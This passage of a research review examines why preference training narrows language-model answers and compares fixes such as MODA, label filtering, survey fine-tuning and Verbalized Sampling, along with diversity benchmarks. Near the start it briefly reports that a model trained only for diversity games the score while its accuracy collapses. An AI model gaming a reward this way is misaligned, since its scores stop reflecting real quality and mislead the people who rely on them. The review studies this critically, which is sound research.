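MODA produced by far the most varied answers to open-ended requests, but it hardly changed the variety of the research ideas. DARLING made the ideas much more varied but much worse. The accuracy figures show that MODA left the model's ordinary abilities intact, but they don't measure the quality of its varied answers, because they come from single answers, given without any role instruction, to questions on subjects such as school maths.

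Some of the varied answers may be of poor quality. With reasoning turned on, MODA's embedding distance on open-ended requests reached 0.909, or an average similarity of 0.09. This is slightly below the similarity Jiang and colleagues found between answers to entirely different requests. Answers this far apart may have little to do with what the user asked, although the two studies may have used different embedding models. On another set of creative requests, the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

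Experiments that removed parts of MODA show that a model can easily game a diversity score. The model trained only for diversity got the highest diversity scores of any version, but its accuracy collapsed when it answered in its roles. Adding the quality and diversity scores together, with no threshold, produced modest variety when diversity had a low weight and lowered accuracy when it had a high one. The penalty for changing language also mattered, because mixing languages can increase embedding distance without adding an idea.

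### Fine-tuning on many people's answers

Much of the loss of variety in models with public checkpoints happens during supervised fine-tuning, before any of these rewards could have an effect. Fine-tuning can also restore variety if the examples are varied enough. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small models on answers from three large opinion surveys, with no extra term for diversity.

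The measure is the chance that two answers to the same question match. If people split evenly between two options, two people's answers match 50% of the time. If a model picks one option 90% of the time, two of its answers match 82% of the time, so the ratio of the model's match rate to people's is 1.64. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's.

Three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5 2B, started close to 1. After about 3,000 examples, all four had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Smaller datasets could move the ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5 2B's ratio rose to 2.2 on one survey before falling back towards 1.

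Skobelev and colleagues found the same movement towards human variety on programming problems, where two of the models had started out more varied than people. They also prove that the gap between the model's and the people's chances of a match is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)},$$

where $p$ is the distribution of people's answers and $q$ is the model's. This is useful for a survey question with five options. For a long story, the divergence is easily larger than 1, and the bound then allows any gap at all.

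These results are consistent with the narrowing that other researchers saw after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning datasets usually have one response per prompt, often written by a model that is already narrow, so a model that imitates them well learns little variety. The surveys contained many people's answers to the same question, but collecting such data for stories or advice would be expensive. A model could also match people's variety without matching their views, since one that reversed a 70% to 30% split would still have a ratio of 1.

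Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested how well this training carries over to new questions, using the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. On unseen questions about political opinions, the average distance from people's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Choosing the single best temperature reduced it only to 0.17. The model improved less on questions from the game show Family Feud, which have short free-form answers, going from about 0.74 to 0.67 on a different distance measure.

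The training had side effects. After training on Family Feud answers, the model often stopped jokes before the punchline and cut off about one story in three, probably because it had learned to give short answers. Its jokes became more varied, but its stories were more often about a girl in a village. Training on political opinions left its conversation unchanged but lowered its scores on a test of general knowledge. Because these results come from a single small model, they are mainly a reason to check for similar effects elsewhere.

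### Asking for several answers at once

Users who can't change a chatbot's training can still change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, which asks for several answers with a probability for each: "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities. Tell me a joke about coffee." They argue that the most likely reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while the most likely reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set, close to what the model learned in pretraining. The new prompt produced five different jokes, whereas requests for a single joke had produced five about a mugging.

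In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time, and human ratings were 25.7% higher. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. More capable models benefited more. Asking for too many answers at once lowered the quality of the answers, so Zhang and colleagues usually asked for about five at a time and repeated the request.

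The contribution of the probabilities is less clear. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with a plain prompt that asks for all the answers, using simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers, the plain prompt covered 92.8% of the possible answers for GPT-4o, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Most of the benefit may come from writing the answers as a list, which lets the model see what it has already written and avoid repeating it. Simple questions are a limited test, though, and stated probabilities might matter more for stories or poems.

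In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) offer a reason why asking once for a whole distribution works better than asking repeatedly for one answer. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls, but gave the right proportions when asked to describe the distribution. Across five such tasks, they measured error on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. Eight prompts that asked for one answer per call, including some with explicit warnings about the bias or step-by-step instructions for sampling, had average errors between 0.43 and 0.52. Asking for a list of examples or a table of probabilities in a single call reduced the error to 0.03.

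The word "cannot" in the title applies to separate calls. A list of examples is also a kind of sample, and the model produced it accurately because it could balance each choice against the others. West and Potts similarly found that trained models chose random numbers more evenly when their earlier choices were in the context.

The same gap appeared with real opinions. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions as people of different ages, incomes and political parties. The combined answers had an average error of 0.46 against the survey results, whereas asking once for the overall distribution gave an error of 0.22, which is still substantial. Their request for probabilities did about as well as Verbalized Sampling.

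Verbalized Sampling gives each user a varied list, but it doesn't guarantee that the lists differ between users. If a thousand people ask for five coffee jokes and all receive the same five, each person has more choice, but the whole group still sees only five jokes instead of one. A program that needs a single answer also needs a rule for choosing from the list. If it always takes the most probable answer, it may return the same joke the model gives when asked for only one.

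### Temperature, reasoning and rephrasing

Raising the temperature restores little variety when a model gives one answer nearly all the probability. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's two most likely answers sometimes differed by more than 14 in log-probability. A 70% to 30% split between such answers would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2. When models generated random people in the DivPO experiment, higher temperatures sharply lowered quality before they fixed the repetition. On d'Aliberti and colleagues' puzzles, a higher temperature did reveal more solutions, though sometimes with lower accuracy.

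Drawing more samples doesn't help much either. When d'Aliberti and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, to solve each programming puzzle 512 times, it found between one and four solutions to puzzles that have several hundred on average. Combining answers from two models covered more solutions than either did alone, because the models tended to give different ones. Combining models should help less on requests where models from different companies give similar answers.

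Turning off reasoning has mixed effects on variety. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' tests, it reduced both accuracy and the number of distinct correct solutions for every model. Among correct answers, variety rose for some models and fell for others. Suppressing Olmo 3's reasoning changed variety little, but most models in *The One-Word Census* gave less conventional answers without reasoning. Users lose nothing by turning off reasoning for a request like naming a tree, which doesn't need it, but on harder problems they would lose accuracy without reliably gaining variety.

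Rephrasing the request seems more useful. Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and where the description of the simulated person appeared, which reduced the error on the survey questions from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. The added variety wasn't purely random, since the gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans moved closer to the real ones. On open-ended questions, rewording alone made answers considerably less predictable, but it can only bring out answers that the model already gives a reasonable probability.

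### Requests with one right answer

A method that helps with jokes can make factual answers worse. If DivPO's reward model doesn't distinguish a true date from a plausible false one, the false date becomes the chosen answer because it is rarer. Training a model to match the spread of people's answers would also teach it their misconceptions, in proportion to how common they are. Methods that spread probability only over verified answers, such as MARA and inverse scaling, have less of this problem because there is nothing to equalize when only one answer passes the check.

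MODA makes variety optional. A role instruction prompts the model for an answer unlike the others, and without one the model answers as usual. An application could use the roles for brainstorming and omit them for factual questions, such as Albert Einstein's birthday. This still requires a decision about each request, and many requests fall between brainstorming and factual recall.

One example prompt in *Forty Shades of Blue* asks for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books. The original model gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MODA's six roles gave six different books, but four of the titles contained the word "night" or "midnight". One of the six, *The Night Fire*, is a recent crime novel and a doubtful choice for such a list.

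## Evaluations that would detect the narrowing

A developer can test whether a likelihood weight or filter narrows a model by examining the feedback that the method discounts, then comparing models trained with and without the method. No published study has done both, so the audit and controlled comparison described here are proposals, though researchers have tried many of the individual measures.

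### Auditing the data before training

The effective sample size gives the number of equally weighted labels that would carry as much information as a weighted dataset:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons for each pair of the three coffee jokes, whose probabilities were 70%, 25% and 5%. Weighting each comparison by the product of its jokes' probabilities reduces the effective sample size from 3,000 to 1,547. With per-token weights on 20-token jokes, it falls only to 2,990. A filter gives each comparison a weight of 1 or 0, so its effective sample size is the number of comparisons it keeps.

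The effective sample size can stay high even when one kind of response loses most of its weight. Suppose unusual responses won 500 of 10,000 labels, and a method gives those labels a weight of 0.05 and the rest a weight of 1. The effective sample size is 9,549, but the unusual winners' share of the total weight has fallen from 5% to 0.3%. Calculating the effective sample size for those 500 labels alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because a weight shared by every label cancels out of the formula. An audit should therefore also report each group's share of the total weight before and after weighting.

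Dialect, genre, viewpoint and originality are sensible groupings to check. For example, a model that learned mostly from standard English will probably assign lower likelihood to other dialects, so a filter could drop many of the labels that favour them. The grouping most relevant to narrowing is whether the label favours the more likely or the less likely response. If a filter keeps 90% of the labels that favour the likelier response and 60% of those that favour the other, it adds a reward bonus of log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, for the likelier one. A developer can calculate before training that, at β = 0.1, this bonus multiplies the likelier response's odds by about 58 at the optimum.

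The audit should also check whether the dropped labels were wrong. The developer could draw a few hundred at random and ask several people to judge each pair again, without showing them the original label or the filter's decision. If the new judges uphold 60% of the dropped labels, the filter mostly removed sound judgements, whereas 20% would mean it mostly removed mistakes. A sample of 400 gives a margin of error of at most five percentage points. The developer should separately count pairs on which the new judges split almost evenly, because these probably reflect differences in taste. The developer should also break down the results by genre, since a filter could remove mostly mistakes in judgements about facts but mostly sound judgements about poems.

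### What tests of filters have found

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested a filter on labels with known errors. They treated one reward model's scores as the truth, added three kinds of error, and used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on summaries and dialogue. One kind reversed labels completely at random. The other two mostly affected pairs with similar scores, as human mistakes might. The filter kept only pairs whose scores differed enough to imply a confident choice.

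Filtering at a confidence threshold of 0.8 removed more than half the pairs but consistently improved results when most errors were in close pairs. It didn't help against random reversals, which were as common among the remaining pairs as before. At 0.99, filtering harmed performance for every kind of error. Gao and colleagues attribute this harm to the loss of data.

Not every filter fails against random errors. A threshold of 0.5 removed nothing, so this filter evidently used only the size of the score gap and ignored whether the label agreed with the scores. PerpCorrect compares the label with the model's own ranking, and it caught many random reversals. In other respects the test favored the filter by giving it a perfect signal that no developer has. The same reward model defined the truth, supplied the confidence scores and graded the trained models.

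*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets, mainly by training Llama 3 8B with DPO. The most consistent method had six public reward models vote on each label and removed the labels that a majority opposed. It gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. Reversing those labels gave a lower average reward than no cleaning on three of the four. On a safety dataset, the average reward was 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 with removal and 3.2 with reversal.

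Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged pairs from one dataset. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, and some had correct labels. Reversing a label can't fix a bad prompt, and it makes a correct label wrong, which is a reason for caution about methods that reverse labels based on evidence from the model itself.

None of the 13 methods filters on likelihood alone. The closest divides a response's perplexity given the prompt by its perplexity without the prompt, then compares this ratio for the chosen and rejected responses. As described, it removes the pairs in which the prompt most increases the predictability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, so it tends to filter out predictable chosen responses. Removing these pairs raised the average reward on two datasets and lowered it on the other two, even though Yeh and Li reported the best of four removal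 rates for each dataset. They also did not include a control that removed the same number of pairs at random.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that they couldn't measure how often a method wrongly flags a good label, because nobody knows which labels are correct. They suggest building a benchmark with partly verified labels. Asking new judges about a sample of dropped labels would provide the same information for a single dataset.

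Selecting preference data can also pull a model towards another model's answers. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scored responses in several ways, including by their similarity to an answer from GPT-4o. It kept the third of the data with high average scores and little variation among the candidate responses. With one training method, Llama 3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval was 25.2% after training on this subset and 17.5% after training on the full dataset. With DPO, the win rate was 17.7% with the subset and 18.2% with the full dataset. If the similarity score selects for GPT-4o's habits as well as its quality, the trained model could become more like GPT-4o while its win rate improves.

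These three studies judged success mainly by rewards, win rates and benchmark scores, not by variety.

### A controlled comparison

A developer could isolate the effect of a likelihood weight by training four versions of a model from the same SFT checkpoint, with the same prompts, responses and labels.

| Version | Treatment of the labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | Every label counts equally | Shows what ordinary preference training does |
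| Random removal | Drops labels at random, matching the other versions' effective sample size | Shows the effect of having less data |
| Likelihood weight | Gives more weight to labels that favour likely responses | Tests the method |
| Inverse weight | Assigns the same set of weights in the opposite order | Tests whether the direction of the weight matters |

Random removal should take the same proportion of labels from each genre as the likelihood method does. Otherwise the mix of prompts could explain a difference between the two. Assigning the same set of weights in the opposite order gives the inverse version the same effective sample size. If the likelihood version is less varied than the random one and the inverse version is more varied, the direction of the weighting is the likely cause. If all three reduced versions lose variety equally, the cause is probably the smaller amount of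 data.

The versions must also be trained to a similar extent, because a model usually loses variety as its reward rises. The developer should save checkpoints often and compare versions at the same gain in reward, using an evaluator that supplied none of the training labels or weights. A second comparison should match the versions on KL divergence from the starting model.

That divergence is useful for matching but measures narrowing poorly. A policy that always tells the most common coffee joke has a divergence of 0.36 from the reference model, while one that tells all three jokes equally often has a divergence of 0.48. Complete collapse onto a conventional answer can therefore produce a smaller divergence than an increase in variety.

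Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. Gao and colleagues repeated their experiments five to ten times, but much of the published evidence on narrowing comes from single runs.

### Variety among good answers

The main outcome should be semantic diversity among responses that pass a quality bar. Shypula and colleagues express this for ordinary text by scoring each pair of responses as

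$$d(y, y') = V(y)\,V(y')\,\big(1 - \mathrm{Sim}(y, y')\big),$$

where $V$ is a quality score from 0 to 1 and Sim is a similarity score on the same scale. Two very different responses contribute little if either is poor. This average still mixes quality with variety, so a developer should also report the variety among acceptable responses alone.

Counting distinct acceptable answers has the same problem, as d'Aliberti and colleagues point out. Suppose one model is right 25% of the time and splits its correct answers evenly between two solutions. Another is always right but uses the same solution 95% of the time. In eight attempts, both find about 1.3 distinct solutions on average. To separate variety from accuracy, d'Aliberti and colleagues calculate the probability that two correct answers use different solutions:

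$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2,$$

where $q_c$ is solution $c$'s share of the correct answers. This gives 0.50 for the first model and 0.095 for the second.

ModeBench applies the measure to a set of puzzles in which a program identifies both correct answers and distinct solutions. On its first three difficulty levels, seven recent frontier models answered 99.1% of questions correctly but averaged only 0.232 for variety. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters scored 0.570, although it answered only 27.3% of its questions. All seven frontier models gave less varied answers on the third level than on the first, while remaining almost perfectly accurate.

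A second evaluation would test whether training preserves good answers to which the base model gives low probability. Before training, the developer could collect answers from people and from several models, have raters pick the good ones, and group them by idea. The test set would be the ideas with the lowest total probability under the base model. The score would be the share of these ideas that a trained model produces in, say, 200 attempts. An idea with a 1% chance per attempt would have an 87% chance of appearing at least once.

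*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) demonstrates part of this method. It samples 1,000 answers to the same open-ended question from each model, groups those with similar embeddings, counts the groups and estimates how many more groups the model could produce. The count measures how many ideas a model has. Raters would still have to judge whether those ideas are good, and base-model likelihoods would be needed to identify the unlikely ones.

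*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* warns that non-expert raters may favour text a model has memorised. It measures novelty as the harmonic mean of a quality score and the share of word sequences that don't appear in the training data. A text with scores of 0.9 for originality and 0.3 for quality gets 0.45, less than one with 0.6 for both. The measure requires access to the training data, which a developer has but outside researchers usually don't.

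The third outcome is similarity to other models. The developer could give the same prompts to a fixed group of released models, find their most common ideas, and measure how often each trained version gives one of them. The starting checkpoint's rate is the baseline. This would detect a method that keeps a model's answers varied but replaces its distinctive ideas with ones common among other models.

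### NoveltyBench

Public benchmarks already measure how much a single model's answers vary. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 prompts that should have many acceptable answers. The researchers wrote 100 of them and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answers every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. A classifier then groups answers together if a user who had seen one would gain nothing from the other, and the benchmark's first score is the number of groups.

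The second score, utility, also considers quality. It assumes that after each answer a user has a probability $p$ of asking for another, and gives no credit for repeated ideas:

$$U = \frac{\sum_i s_i\, n_i\, u_i}{\sum_i s_i}, \qquad s_i = p^{\,i-1}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the chance that the user sees answer $i$, $u_i$ is the answer's quality on a scale from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if its idea is new and 0 otherwise. The benchmark sets $p$ to 0.8. Ten versions of one answer with a quality of 8 score about 1.8, while ten different answers, each with a quality of 5, score 5.

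| Model | Distinct answers out of ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers but had a low utility score, so many of those answers were presumably poor. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility of the 20 models tested.

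Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers the paper prints. Overall, the researchers' answers were more varied than those of most models. The researchers describe their group as homogeneous because its members came from one institution, and a wider group's answers would probably have varied more. They also acknowledge that users may want consistent advice about a car.

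The classifier's errors limit how finely the benchmark can distinguish models. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs according to the paper's main text, but 71% according to an appendix. If it wrongly separated equivalent answers 20% of the time, and its errors were independent, a model whose answers were all equivalent would score about 2 instead of 1. The classifier probably makes fewer mistakes on nearly identical answers, but small differences between low scores may still be due to its errors.

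Published scores also depend on the implementation. NoveltyBench's online leaderboard gives each model exactly one more distinct answer than the paper does, which looks like a difference in counting. Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench*, a separate implementation, produced 2.62 distinct answers for GPT-4o mini, close to the paper's 2.65. Its utility score was 3.55, compared with 3.11 in the paper, because its default reward model is different. A developer comparing four versions should run them all through the same code and reward model.

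The leaderboard's 20 results all date from March 2025. ModeBench has more recent results, including some for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but it covers only problems whose answers a program can check.

### Matching the measure to the request

NoveltyBench applies one classifier to every kind of request. Jain and colleagues instead use an automated judge and tell it what counts as a meaningful difference for each of eight types of task. For a story, this could be a different plot or genre. They compared several measures with the majority opinion of 11 people on 105 pairs of answers. The correlation was between 0.90 and 0.94 for judges with these definitions, 0.78 for embedding distance, 0.63 for vocabulary and 0.60 for NoveltyBench's classifier.

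The judges' advantage over embedding distance was much smaller for creative writing, where the three judges scored between 0.67 and 0.87 and embedding distance scored 0.79. Each task type had only 15 pairs, so these figures are rough. For stories and poems, embeddings may be about as good as a carefully instructed judge.

Jain and colleagues also show why the comparison should include questions with one right answer. Over five attempts at such a question, raising the temperature or asking for diverse responses produced about two different answers. With instructions suited to the type of task, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave only one. An inverse weight that makes stories more varied but also produces new answers to factual questions would fail part of the proposed comparison.

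### Misleading measurements

Word variety can rise while meaning narrows, as it did in Olmo 3's stories. Embedding measures can also overstate gains in variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding measure of variety nearly tripled, from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. A developer should therefore have people label the ideas in at least a sample of the answers.

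Results at a single temperature can also be misleading. If the choice between two answers depends on a single token, an 80/20 split at a temperature of 1 becomes about 91/9 at 0.6. NoveltyBench samples at 1, whereas Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6, so their results aren't directly comparable. Shypula and colleagues found that quality-adjusted variety fell at both very low and very high temperatures. Evaluators should sample each of the four versions at several temperatures and compare them where their quality is equal. If a small increase in temperature restores the likelihood version's variety without lowering quality, the loss is easy to fix.

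Similarity scores for a model's answers to one prompt need two baselines. The first is the similarity between answers that express different ideas. The second is the similarity between human answers to the same prompt, with checks that people wrote them.

A judge that favours typical text can understate the loss of variety and make the more varied model look worse. Suppose every response is good, but the judge passes 95% of typical responses and only 50% of unusual ones. If 20% of the likelihood version's responses are unusual, 86% of its responses pass, and 12% of those are unusual. If 40% of the inverse version's responses are unusual, 77% pass, and 26% of those are unusual. The measured gap in unusual responses is then 14 points instead of 20, and the inverse version's pass rate is nine points lower even though its responses are just as good. People could rate a random sample of passed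 and rejected responses at each level of likelihood, and the developer could then adjust the pass threshold until equally good responses pass at the same rate at every level.
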